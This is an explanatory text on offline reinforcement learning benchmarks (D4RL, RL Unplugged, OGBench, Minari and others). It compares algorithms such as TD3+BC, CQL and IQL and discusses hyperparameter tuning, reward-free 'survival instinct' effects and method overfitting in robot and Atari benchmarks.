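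An online agent would try the action, get a return of 2 and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't try it. Fujimoto and Gu (2021) call this problem *extrapolation error* in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Most offline algorithms deal with it through some form of *pessimism*, by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or lowering the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

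### What D4RL contains

Early papers on learning from fixed datasets mostly used data from their authors' own training runs and had no standard way of scoring the results. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shared set of tasks, each pairing a training dataset, typically a million steps long, with a simulator for scoring the finished policy.

Fu and colleagues considered using data from real systems for D4RL, but chose simulators that researchers already trusted. To score a policy on a real system, a researcher must either run it there, which other laboratories can't easily repeat, or estimate its return from existing records. Such estimates were too unreliable. In a 2017 contest on placing advertisements, the dataset was exceptionally large, yet the estimates varied so much that the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline.

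The best-known datasets use three of the MuJoCo robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For Hopper, the main four are:

| Dataset | Source of the data | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | A policy with random initial weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | A SAC agent whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | Everything in that agent's memory from its training up to the medium level | 200,920 |
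| medium-expert | Equal amounts of expert and weaker data | 2,000,000 |

The other tasks require abilities that these datasets barely test. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot called Ant must walk through a maze and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the goal. In most of the recordings, it was walking to a location other than the goal. The "play" datasets contain trips between hand-picked locations, and the "diverse" ones use random locations.

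In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom must hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball. The "human" datasets contain only 25 demonstrations per task. The "cloned" datasets mix these demonstrations with recordings of a policy trained to imitate them, and the "expert" datasets come from a policy trained further with reinforcement learning.

In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm has to put a kitchen into a given state, such as one with the microwave open, the kettle on the right burner and the light on. All the data come from people. In the "complete" dataset, they carry out the required steps in order. Some recordings in the "partial" dataset solve the whole task, but none in the "mixed" dataset do.

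### Joining two recordings

An agent can solve the mixed kitchen task only by combining parts of different recordings, which Fu and colleagues call *stitching*. For example, one recording might go from A to B and another from B to C, where the reward is. If no recording goes from A to C, an agent starting at A has to combine the two to reach the reward.

An algorithm that learns values can still find the route. The second recording raises the estimated value of B, because a reward follows from there. The first recording then raises the value of A, because it leads to B. If each leg takes one step, arriving at C gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, then B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9. The agent goes to B as in the first recording, then on to C as in the second. Behaviour cloning doesn't estimate values, so at B it copies whichever action was most common in the data, regardless of where that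 action led.

Stitching is easiest when the recordings pass through the same state. Recordings from the kitchen environment rarely do, so the agent also has to generalise between similar states.

### The D4RL score

D4RL reports a normalised score:

score = 100 × (return − random) / (expert − random)

This is the human-normalised score from Atari as a percentage, with an expert in place of the games tester. A score of 100 corresponds to a trained SAC agent on the MuJoCo robots, to a policy that first imitated people and then improved through reinforcement learning on Adroit, and to an estimate of the highest possible score on AntMaze and FrankaKitchen. A policy can therefore score more than 100 on Hopper by beating the SAC agent, and an average over all of D4RL combines scores with different meanings.

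In the first tests, existing algorithms did best on data from trained agents, the kind of data their designers had used. They struggled when the data had not been collected for the task, as in the larger mazes. Except on Hopper, they did only about as well on the medium-expert datasets as on the medium ones, even though the medium-expert data included expert behaviour. Several beat an online SAC agent on Adroit and AntMaze, where an agent learning from scratch rarely finds the reward.

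### RL Unplugged

Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues released RL Unplugged, another offline benchmark, the same year. It covers four existing task suites, and its Atari and Control Suite parts contain 46 games and nine robot tasks, according to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021). Prudencio and colleagues point out that all its data come from agents trained online, whereas D4RL also includes data from people and hand-written controllers.

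*Replay across Experiments* (2023) describes how the RL Unplugged team made some of their datasets. For a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg into a hole, they recorded a trained agent, kept only a sample of its episodes and removed two-thirds of the successful ones, so that an agent learning from the data couldn't simply copy successful episodes. This method lets researchers control the difficulty, but Fu and colleagues objected that data from training runs don't resemble the mixture of sources found in practice. The objection also applies to D4RL's own MuJoCo datasets, which became the most widely reported part of the benchmark.

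To keep tuning separate from evaluation, D4RL designates some tasks for choosing settings and others only for measuring results. RL Unplugged likewise sets aside environments for validation. Many later papers did not keep to such a split.

### Four algorithms on the same data

D4RL gave researchers a common table in which they could compare very different ideas. Four algorithms became regular entries:

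- **Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** adds a penalty to the critic's training that pushes down the values of actions outside the data.
- **Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never uses the value of an action outside the data. It learns values from recorded actions only, then clones those actions, giving more weight to the ones that turned out better than expected.
- **TD3+BC** is the TD3 algorithm with a behaviour cloning term, from Fujimoto and Gu.
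- **Decision Transformer** estimates no values. It treats an episode as a sequence, as a language model treats text, and predicts the next action from earlier states and actions and the return still to come. To use it, the researcher enters a high target return.

TD3+BC shows the basic trade-off most clearly, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it for teaching. The policy maximises the average over the dataset of

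λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. The first term favours actions with high estimated values, and the second penalises the policy for moving away from the data. With actions between −1 and 1, the penalty for each part of an action is at most 4, while Q can be in the hundreds on one task and below 1 on another. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of Q, so that the balance stays similar across tasks.

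*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports results for most of these methods side by side. CQL+ is its modified version of CQL, and "10% cloning" means behaviour cloning on only the tenth of the episodes with the highest returns:

| Dataset | SAC | Cloning | 10% cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1.5 | 56.8 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 73.7 |
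| hopper-medium-replay | 13.4 | 45.1 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 94.3 | 96.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 1.3 | 55.4 | 102.1 | 75.1 | 89.5 | 102.9 |
| Total, nine locomotion datasets | 90.3 | 461.0 | 628.2 | 586.8 | 696.5 | 731.9 |

SAC, which has no protection against overvaluing actions, hardly beat random play on hopper-medium-expert, even though half the data came from an expert. The offline algorithms scored between 75 and 103 on the same dataset. On this evidence, researchers had made real progress on overvaluation, the central difficulty.

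The 10% cloning results make the rest of the progress look smaller. Although this method ignores rewards after selecting episodes and can't stitch, its total score beat TD3+BC's and reached 90% of IQL's. Finding good episodes and copying them is therefore enough for much of the locomotion benchmark. Value learning helped most on the medium-replay data, where IQL led by 24 points on both Hopper and Walker2d.

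Filtering can also fail badly. On the human pen-twirling data, 10% cloning kept only two or three of the 25 demonstrations and scored −0.4, while ordinary cloning scored 66.9.

### How little an algorithm needed

Fujimoto and Gu designed TD3+BC to find out how simple an offline algorithm could be. They changed one line of code in TD3's policy update and rescaled the observations. On 15 MuJoCo datasets, TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3. Fisher-BRC, one of the leading algorithms of the time, scored 974.6, CQL scored 764.3 and behaviour cloning scored 595.3. TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train, compared with over two hours for Fisher-BRC and over four for CQL.

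The CQL result needs some caution, because Fujimoto and Gu reran CQL's published code and got lower scores than its designers had reported. The near tie with Fisher-BRC still shows that Fisher-BRC's added complexity improved performance little on these datasets.

Fujimoto and Gu also removed the implementation details that CQL and Fisher-BRC had added to SAC, such as different network sizes and a constant bonus on every reward, and performance dropped sharply on many datasets. Engstrom and colleagues had found something similar for PPO, but the consequences are worse offline because a user who can't run the policy has no easy way to check whether such a detail helps on a new problem. Neither the CQL paper nor the Fisher-BRC paper mentioned separate data for tuning, so Fujimoto and Gu assumed that the designers had chosen the details with D4RL in mind.

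TD3+BC became a standard baseline, and other researchers then improved it with similar details. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents ReBRAC, which adds several recent design choices to TD3+BC, such as a deeper critic, and achieves leading results on D4RL.

Fujimoto and Gu found that their simple method did not solve the problem of inconsistent performance. When they ran a finished policy for ten episodes, the worst episode often scored far below the average, while policies that TD3 had learned online were much steadier. Scores also varied widely between checkpoints near the end of training. D4RL tables report averages, which don't show this variation, but anyone deploying a single policy needs to know how badly it can perform.

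### Learning from the wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether high scores on D4RL depend on the rewards at all. They replaced the rewards in the datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained standard offline algorithms and scored the policies with the true reward.

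An algorithm called ATAC learned good policies on several Hopper and Walker2d datasets even when all the rewards were set to zero. These policies often did much better than behaviour cloning, and in a few cases they beat policies trained on the true rewards. Since zero rewards don't indicate that the agent should hop forward, that information had to come from something other than the rewards.

Li and colleagues explain it with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. The recordings that touched the lava stopped immediately, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm gives the lowest possible value to anything outside the data and subtracts a penalty proportional to

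1 / √n

where n is how often an action appears in the data for that state. If all the rewards are zero, the main difference between two paths is how soon they leave the familiar part of the data. A path into the lava leaves it quickly, and the path to the key never does. The agent goes to the key without any information that the key is good.

Hopper works in much the same way. An episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes have higher returns, and in hopper-medium the return is almost proportional to the episode's length. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they removed the final step of each fall from the data. A policy that stays within the remaining data has to keep the robot upright, and the robot in those recordings stays upright by hopping forward. Gym's rule of ending episodes at a fall had also helped the DIAYN algorithm learn to hop without rewards.

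The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning. The medium-replay datasets contain many ways of staying upright, some of them poor, and agents generally needed the true reward to choose between them. Among the algorithms, CQL failed almost completely on Walker2d with wrong rewards, whereas Decision Transformer's scores hardly depended on the rewards.

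With about 16,000 trained agents on D4RL and another robot benchmark, Meta-World, the evidence for the effect is strong. It can even be useful to someone who has careful recordings and no good reward function. As a test of whether an algorithm learns from rewards, however, hopper-medium is weak. Li and colleagues suggest training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well, and they use the results to measure a dataset's bias:

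bias = best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return with wrong rewards)

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards still gives 80, the bias is 5. If that reward gives 0, the bias is 1, and any high score must come from the true reward.

### Tuning in the simulator

D4RL's simulators let researchers score a policy accurately, but also let them score hundreds of policies and publish the best, which someone with only a dataset can't do. Tuning matters for online algorithms too, but in that setting the agent is allowed to interact with the environment anyway. In offline learning, every trial run uses interaction that the method is meant to avoid.

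*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2021) calculates how results depend on the number of policies a user can try. If three settings of an algorithm produce policies that score 10, 50 and 90, a user who can run only one, chosen at random, gets 50 on average. A user who can run two and keep the better one gets about 77 on average, and a user who can run all three gets 90, which is the score papers usually report.

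They applied this idea to published Hopper results from NeoRL, another offline benchmark:

| Algorithm | Settings tested | Best of 1 | Best of 3 | Best of 8 | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,477 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,318 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

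With one trial, CQL and behaviour cloning are practically equal, and with three, cloning leads. CRR and BREMEN also change places between three and eight trials. A paper that reported only the last column would miss these changes and present CQL as the clear winner. Part of CQL's final lead comes from having ten times as many settings to choose from as cloning, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov ran further tests in finance, energy management and industrial control with the same number of settings for each method. Cloning was again competitive when the user could try only a few policies.

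Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that the field had never agreed on what "offline" allows. They distinguish four situations: a user may deploy one policy without testing it, test several policies before choosing one, choose between several policies while they are in use, or continue to train a policy after deploying it. Many papers describe their method as purely offline but report scores that require testing many policies before deployment. Because the amount of testing varies and often goes unreported, these scores can't be compared directly.

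Their remedy is to count every test episode. They also define a method to include the range from which its settings come, and this range has to stay the same for all datasets. The evaluation works as follows:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the range, and record each policy's returns over many episodes.
2. Draw eight of the policies and simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time. A standard rule picks the next policy to test, favouring those with high returns so far and those with few tests.
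3. After each episode, note which policy the user would choose and look up its true average.
4. Repeat this 500 times and plot the average result against the number of test episodes.

Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, three model-based algorithms, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, never ranked above sixth or beat behaviour cloning. Their designers had originally tested them only on MuJoCo tasks. Earlier versions of these algorithms also had the environment's rule for ending an episode built in, so they did not have to learn what counts as a fall.

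Testing more policies sometimes led to a worse choice. On hopper-medium, some ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average but occasionally produced an excellent episode. A user who ran each policy only once could easily pick one of these policies after a lucky episode. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's calculation does not account for this because it assumes that one test gives a policy's true average.

A better solution would be to tune from the dataset alone. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) train several models of the environment on the data and use them to predict how well a policy would perform. Where the models' predictions differ, the data contain little relevant information and the prediction is uncertain. Settings chosen this way performed about as well as, or better than, those chosen with Jackson and colleagues' online testing procedure, and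 required no test episodes. However, the predictions depend on models learned from the same limited data, and Fellows and colleagues note that standard benchmark datasets cover few kinds of behaviour. How well the approach works on messier records is not yet known.

### 162,864 policies

In September 2026, Omi, Bae and colleagues published a far larger comparison, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. They tested most algorithms with about 200 different settings on each dataset. Half of the datasets came from Atari games, and the rest included robot tasks, mazes and regenerated versions of D4RL tasks.

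They first ran several algorithms using the original code and recommended settings, then compared the results with those of their own tuned versions. On the 49 datasets shared by both comparisons, tuning raised the scores substantially and changed the ranking. IQL had been behind BCQ, an older method that restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the data. After tuning, IQL was ahead on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. The ranking based on published settings had therefore partly reflected how well those settings suited the new datasets.

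Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% with outliers excluded. Testing only two settings with 20 seeds each may therefore produce precise scores for two bad settings. On the robot and maze tasks, trying 25 to 50 settings was enough to get most of the possible improvement, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize.

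The choice of datasets could also change which algorithm won. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 robot and maze datasets. On both measures, the winner differed from that of the full collection in about 25% of the subsets with 10 datasets and about 15% of those with 20. Published comparisons often use this few datasets. The main results for Decision Transformer, for example, came from nine D4RL locomotion datasets and four Atari games.

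Algorithm rankings carried over especially badly between sources of data. Omi and colleagues grouped the datasets by whether they came from people, scripts, cloned policies, reinforcement learning agents, or agents guided by a planner. Rankings agreed less between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes. This supports Fu and colleagues' decision to include several sources, and it counts against judging algorithms mainly on the MuJoCo datasets.

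Imitation methods did very well overall. ACT, which copies short sequences of actions, led on the robot and maze tasks, and behaviour cloning on the best episodes led on Atari. The scoring scale may favour such methods. A score of 1 means matching the dataset's average return, however poor, and the optimality gap gives no credit for exceeding it, although doing so is part of the purpose of offline reinforcement learning.

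The study also tuned the algorithms in the simulator, scoring each policy over 100 episodes, for a total of about 16 million test episodes. The results can show what the algorithms are capable of, but someone with only a dataset could not have found the same settings. For such users, Omi and colleagues combined the best settings from other environments into a single default for each algorithm. On 25 environments that were not used to choose them, these defaults raised the interquartile mean from 0.47 to 0.70, while full tuning raised it to 0.93. The defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any testing on the new task.

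Omi and colleagues also warn against copying scores from older papers, because D4RL's datasets exist in several versions. On hopper-medium, Fujimoto and Gu reported 99.5 for TD3+BC, but the 2023 table above has 55.9. Behaviour cloning's score rose from 30.0 to 56.8. The later table uses version 2 of the data, and a change of version most likely explains the differences. A new algorithm that scored 80 would beat TD3+BC in the later table but lose to it in the earlier one.

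### What came after D4RL

By 2024, the best scores on many D4RL tasks left little room for improvement. Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues (2024) made this point in *D5RL* and also objected that D4RL's MuJoCo robots don't correspond to any real machine. Their benchmark instead simulates three robots that people can buy: the four-legged A1 and the arms Franka and WidowX. In the arm tasks, the agent gets camera images instead of exact positions, and the objects, lighting and camera angles vary.

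The data are also more realistic. They include 20 hours of new recordings of people operating the Franka arm by remote control. Some of these people were experts carrying out a task, and others were just playing with the objects. One dataset for the A1 contains an agent's attempts to walk at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second, and a new agent has to learn from them to walk at 0.7. D5RL also tests whether an agent can continue to improve online after learning from the data, which D4RL had no standard way to measure.

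Offline algorithms did well on the walking tasks, but none reliably beat behaviour cloning on the realistic arm tasks, even those that required stitching. High scores on D4RL did not mean that researchers had solved the problems it was designed to represent.

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) criticises both D4RL and RL Unplugged as small and synthetic. It offers more realistic data from more than a million games of the strategy game StarCraft II, mostly between human amateurs. Offline agents trained on this data won over 90% of their games against an earlier agent trained by imitation.

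*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) keeps to synthetic data so that researchers can change one property of a dataset at a time. It has 85 datasets and addresses a different limitation of D4RL, whose tasks mostly have a single goal. The data contain no rewards, and the agent has to learn to reach any state from any other. Each task tests the agent on five goals and measures how often it succeeds.

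OGBench's tasks are also longer. D4RL's longest AntMaze task takes at least about 400 steps, while a humanoid robot maze in OGBench takes about 3,000. One OGBench puzzle requires up to 24 separate manipulations, compared with four in FrankaKitchen. Some of OGBench's mazes add random events, which Fu and colleagues had listed as missing from D4RL. Park and colleagues judged that AntMaze, which Fu and colleagues had built to test stitching, doesn't require an agent to combine recordings to reach new goals.

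To delay saturation, Park and colleagues aimed to include in each type of task at least one version on which the best current method succeeds only 20–30% of the time. Such a version can be solved from the data but leaves room for better methods. Researchers now also use OGBench for ordinary offline learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) turns ten of the standard environments into 50 tasks by fixing one goal at a time and adding rewards to the data.

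D4RL's original code no longer has active maintainers, and many offline datasets could not be recreated after the code of their environments changed. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), from the Farama Foundation, addresses these problems with a common dataset format and a library that records data from any Gymnasium environment. Its collection holds 338 datasets with 55 million steps in total, including a complete regeneration of D4RL with public scripts. It also includes baseline scores for six algorithms on the regenerated D4RL and MuJoCo data. The new datasets follow the old procedures but are not identical to the originals, so researchers who switch to Minari have to rerun older algorithms on the new data before comparing anything with them.

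## How a research field overfits to its benchmarks

*Method overfitting* occurs when researchers fit an algorithm or its settings to a benchmark's tasks and the algorithm's advantage does not carry over to other tasks. This can happen even when the trained policies perform well on new levels, so a test for agent overfitting doesn't rule it out. Whiteson and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 paper by Emanuel Falkenauer.

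Whether a specialised algorithm is overfitted depends on what it is for. Whiteson and colleagues call the range of problems an algorithm should solve its *target distribution*. Adapting an algorithm to that range at the expense of other problems is *fitting*, which they consider always desirable. Adapting it to the evaluation at the expense of the target distribution is overfitting. A helicopter controller that can't drive a car is not overfitted. But nobody needs a mountain car policy, so a paper with mountain car results implicitly makes a claim about other tasks. Readers can't test that claim unless the paper names those tasks.

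A lead on a benchmark can also come from luck. Two retests help to tell the causes apart:

| Source of the lead | New seeds, same tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from noise | Disappears | Disappears |
| Specialisation | Remains | Disappears |
| General improvement | Remains | Remains |

### Selection from noise

Suppose a team tries 20 variants of an algorithm that are all equally good. It trains each variant with five seeds, and single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. An average of five runs then has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. The highest of 20 such averages lies, on average, 1.87 of these standard deviations above the true value:

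1.87 × 10/√5 ≈ 8.4

The winning variant therefore looks about 8 points better than it is, and its lead disappears when someone trains it again with new seeds. The same calculation gives the expected exaggeration, in points, for other experiments:

| Variants tried | 5 seeds each | 20 seeds each | 100 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

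If some variants really are better, selection partly finds those, and less of the winner's lead is luck.

A field can produce this exaggeration without anyone cheating. If 20 laboratories each try one variant and only the one with the best result publishes, readers see the same 8 points. A later paper that copies the published score as its baseline has to beat an inflated number, which favours another lucky result.

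More seeds would help, but *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that the scale of typical experiments often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence.

Some benchmarks even let researchers select policies using the test itself. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five suites of simulated robot manipulation tasks in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*. The most popular, LIBERO, appeared in 79 papers in March 2026 alone. It has no separate validation tasks, so a team can save several versions of a policy during training and report whichever does best on the test. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately did this with a small model, its best versions succeeded in 97.6% of episodes on average, compared with 95.1% for its final versions. Some saved versions probably were better policies, so luck may not explain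 the whole gap. But 2.5 points is a large difference on LIBERO, where the best published scores on the four groups of tasks range from 98.8% to 100%.

They also checked papers that claimed to beat the previous best result on LIBERO. From the published averages, they could prove that the improvement was statistically significant in only 19.8% of cases. Many of the other improvements may still be real. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 485 of 500 test episodes and a new one in 490. If the new policy succeeds everywhere the old one did and in five more episodes, the gain is significant at the 5% level. If it fixes all 15 of the old failures but fails in 10 other episodes, the gain is not significant. The averages are 97% and 98% in both cases, so readers need the result of every episode to tell them apart.

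### Specialisation

Running more seeds doesn't reveal specialisation, because an algorithm with built-in knowledge of a task does well on that task every time. An experiment by Whiteson and colleagues shows how a benchmark can reward such knowledge over the ability to learn it. They used *tile coding*, which divides the range of each state variable into cells and learns a value for each. The cells work best if they match the range of values that occur. On a single familiar task, the designer can find that range by trial and error, so an algorithm that finds it on its own has no advantage.

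The researchers generated variants of mountain car and two other classic tasks by adding noise to the movements and rescaling or distorting the observations. They compared an adaptive program, which adjusted its cells to the values observed so far, with a fixed program, whose cells covered every value possible in any variant. A third, informed program received the exact range of values for each variant. For each program, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 variants and tested the best combination on 100 new variants. The adaptive program beat the fixed one on all three tasks and roughly matched the informed one.

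The result shows that a single-environment benchmark can fail to measure a useful ability. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the variants to favour adaptation, so the result is not evidence that this form of tile coding is generally better.

The choice of which settings to tune can also be specific to a benchmark. Omi and colleagues found that most of the offline algorithms they tested were sensitive mainly to one to three settings, but these often changed from one dataset to another. A researcher who learns what to tune on one suite may therefore tune the wrong settings on the next.

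In SimplerEnv, another of the audited suites, a team can specialise through its choice of training data. The suite simulates real robots, and its standard training data for one robot arm are recordings of the real arm. But the rules allow any training data, so a high score does not necessarily show that a policy can transfer skills from real recordings to a simulator. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations per task in the simulator itself, with the objects within a few millimetres of their official starting positions, and trained a separate small policy for each of four tasks. Together, these policies, prepared for this particular test, solved 91 of the 96 test episodes, almost matching the reported score of 92 for X-VLA, a general-purpose model about 40 times larger.

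### Five games for tuning, fifty for testing

The Arcade Learning Environment originally came with a safeguard against specialisation. Bellemare and colleagues tuned and refined their algorithms on five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They then tested them on 50 other games, drawn at random from 123 suitable ones. They wrote that researchers should ideally run this test only once and make no changes afterwards.

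The split exposed a weakness in DISCO, a method that detects moving objects on the screen, sorts them into classes and learns from their positions and speeds. Bellemare and colleagues reported that it did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the unseen ones. For comparison, BASS, their best method overall, learns from the colours in each part of the screen:

| Game | Used for | DISCO | BASS |
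|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Tuning | 755 | 860 |
| Seaquest | Tuning | 422 | 665 |
| Space Invaders | Tuning | 239 | 250 |
| Battle Zone | Testing | 0 | 12,751 |
| River Raid | Testing | 0 | 1,438 |
| Time Pilot | Testing | 0 | 2,300 |

DISCO scored zero in six test games where the other four learning methods all scored points, although they scored very few in one of the six, Montezuma's Revenge. Each result was an average over 30 training runs, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. DISCO also had the lowest score of the five methods on three of the tuning games. A paper that reported only the tuning games would have shown that DISCO was weak, but not that it could fail completely.

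Researchers did not keep to the split between tuning games and test games. In 2017, Machado and colleagues found that some papers chose settings using the whole suite, while others tuned them separately for each game. They recommended returning to the split. Eight years later, Castro wrote that splitting the games had "become less common" and that researchers usually presented results on a single set of games.

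One likely reason is that the rule puts those who follow it at a disadvantage. A team that tuned on five games appears in the same results table as teams that tuned on all of them, and the table doesn't show which games each team tuned on.

The split would also have lost some of its value even if everyone had followed it. The test results are public, and researchers build on methods that did well and drop those that did badly. A new algorithm therefore inherits design choices that researchers kept partly because they worked on the test games, even if its own designers tune on only five games. A field that uses the same 50 test games for a decade repeatedly selects methods on them, even when each paper runs the test only once.

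### Retesting robot policies

The most direct evidence comes from retesting finished policies under slightly different conditions. Jiang and colleagues did this on CALVIN, where a simulated robot arm carries out five written instructions in a row at a table with blocks on it. The score is the average number of instructions completed. In the most common version, policies train on three scenes and take the test in a fourth. The blocks can start anywhere within a certain range during training, but the official test always uses the same positions. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else:

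| Policy | Official positions | New positions | Loss | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 21% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 23% |
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 25% |

Jiang and colleagues point out that later policies lost more, as one would expect if the field had gradually adapted to the official positions. But X-VLA, the newest of the three, also started with the highest score, and all three lost similar shares of their scores. The ranking stayed the same, and X-VLA's lead over RoboFlamingo shrank from 1.80 instructions to 1.27, so about 70% of the apparent progress remained.

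The official positions may also be easier than average, in which case even a policy that nobody had tuned on the test would score lower on the new ones. Since the new positions come from the training range, Jiang and colleagues can rule out unfamiliar conditions as the cause of the drop, but not greater difficulty. The similar percentage losses fit this explanation fairly well. Either way, the official score overstates how well these policies handle blocks across the whole range.

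The audit distinguishes two ways of fitting a test. A benchmark draws its test episodes from some distribution, such as scenes with the blocks in certain places. In *distribution overfitting*, a policy suits that narrow distribution but not the wider range of conditions it should handle. In *sample overfitting*, it suits only the particular episodes in the official test. To check for sample overfitting, Jiang and colleagues drew new episodes from the benchmark's own generator:

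- On LIBERO, they redrew the starting states and ran 10,000 episodes for each of three policies. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point.
- On CALVIN, they drew new sequences of instructions but kept the official block positions. Scores changed by at most 0.11 instructions, compared with losses of 0.50 to 1.03 when they moved the blocks.

These policies therefore showed little sign of sample overfitting. Even after years of competition on the same episodes, they did not perform much better on those episodes than on new ones of the same kind.

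On SimplerEnv, the researchers changed a task in which the robot has to put a green block on a yellow one. They reversed the colours in the instruction, started the blocks on top of other blocks, or randomised the positions of the blocks and the arm. All three conditions occur in the training data. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Condition | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | Dexbotic | X-VLA |
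|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | 20.8 | 25.3 | 44.8 | 59.7 |
| Colours reversed | 9.7 | 16.0 | 47.6 | 53.1 |
| Blocks raised | 22.2 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 31.3 |
| Random positions | 10.8 | 16.0 | 38.9 | 55.6 |

X-VLA's lead over CogACT-Base fell from 39 points to 9 when the blocks were raised, but grew slightly under the other two changes. The stronger policies followed the instruction better but still depended on the height of the blocks. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the suite's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so a policy may do best by assuming every block is on the table.

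The retests cover only a few policies, partly because most teams do not release both the trained policy and the program that produced its score. They also can't detect luck in training, because a lucky seed can produce a policy that really is better and scores better in every retest. Only training the algorithm again would show whether it reliably produces such policies. These policies also learned mainly from demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about algorithms that learn by trial and error.

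### What image classifiers can tell us

Researchers have studied the reuse of test sets more thoroughly in image classification. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure, then retested existing classifiers on it. Accuracy fell, but the rankings mostly stayed the same. This suggests that years of selection had hardly fitted the classifiers to the old images, because otherwise the leaders should have lost the most accuracy and some should have changed places. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were harder.

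Liao, Taori and colleagues found similar results in *Are We Learning Yet?*, their 2021 review of 107 papers on evaluation across machine learning. Reusing a test set breaks a basic assumption of testing, yet even a decade of reuse had caused "little-to-no overfitting" on several popular benchmarks and in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle. They caution that most of this evidence concerns classification.

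The finding may not carry over fully to reinforcement learning. A classifier's score is an average over thousands of images, so chance has little effect on it, while many reinforcement learning scores are based on five training runs or fewer. Choosing methods that only scored well by chance should therefore be a larger problem there.

Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new images of the same kind. Most reinforcement learning benchmarks already include a similar check, because agents play new episodes of the same game each time researchers evaluate them. But this check can't show whether an algorithm is specialised to that game. Tests on other tasks are less reassuring, since rankings changed between two versions of Hopper, between subsets of Atari games and between sources of offline data.

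Liao and colleagues treat whether progress on one problem carries over to another as a separate question, which they call *external validity*. Progress may carry over fully, partly, or not at all. ResNets, a type of image network, beat an older design on ImageNet and also on CIFAR-10, a set of smaller images. But among networks first trained on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to be better at classifying chest X-rays. In a sample of 103 machine learning papers, more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer, which gives readers little evidence about transfer.

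Taboga and colleagues cite this review when they warn that repeated testing on the same benchmarks may produce overfitting instead of real progress. The review's findings on test reuse support that warning less strongly than the citation suggests. Its examples of failed transfer are a better reason to test on new kinds of tasks.

### Whether to retire a saturated suite

Many researchers now consider Atari and parts of D4RL saturated. The field can replace a saturated suite or use it differently. Castro agrees that chasing scores risks overfitting but wants to keep Atari for studying how algorithms work. Readers and reviewers know the games well, which helps them judge an unexpected result. Researchers have also extended the suite with continuous joystick control, partly hidden screens and multiplayer games, so they can study new questions on familiar tasks. Castro also worries that researchers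 who build a new suite to test a particular ability may introduce their own biases.

Researchers can also use an old suite to check for overfitting. BBF, an agent designed for the Atari benchmark that allows only two hours of play, reached superhuman scores on it. Its designers also trained it for longer to check that it was not fitted to the short limit and could keep improving.

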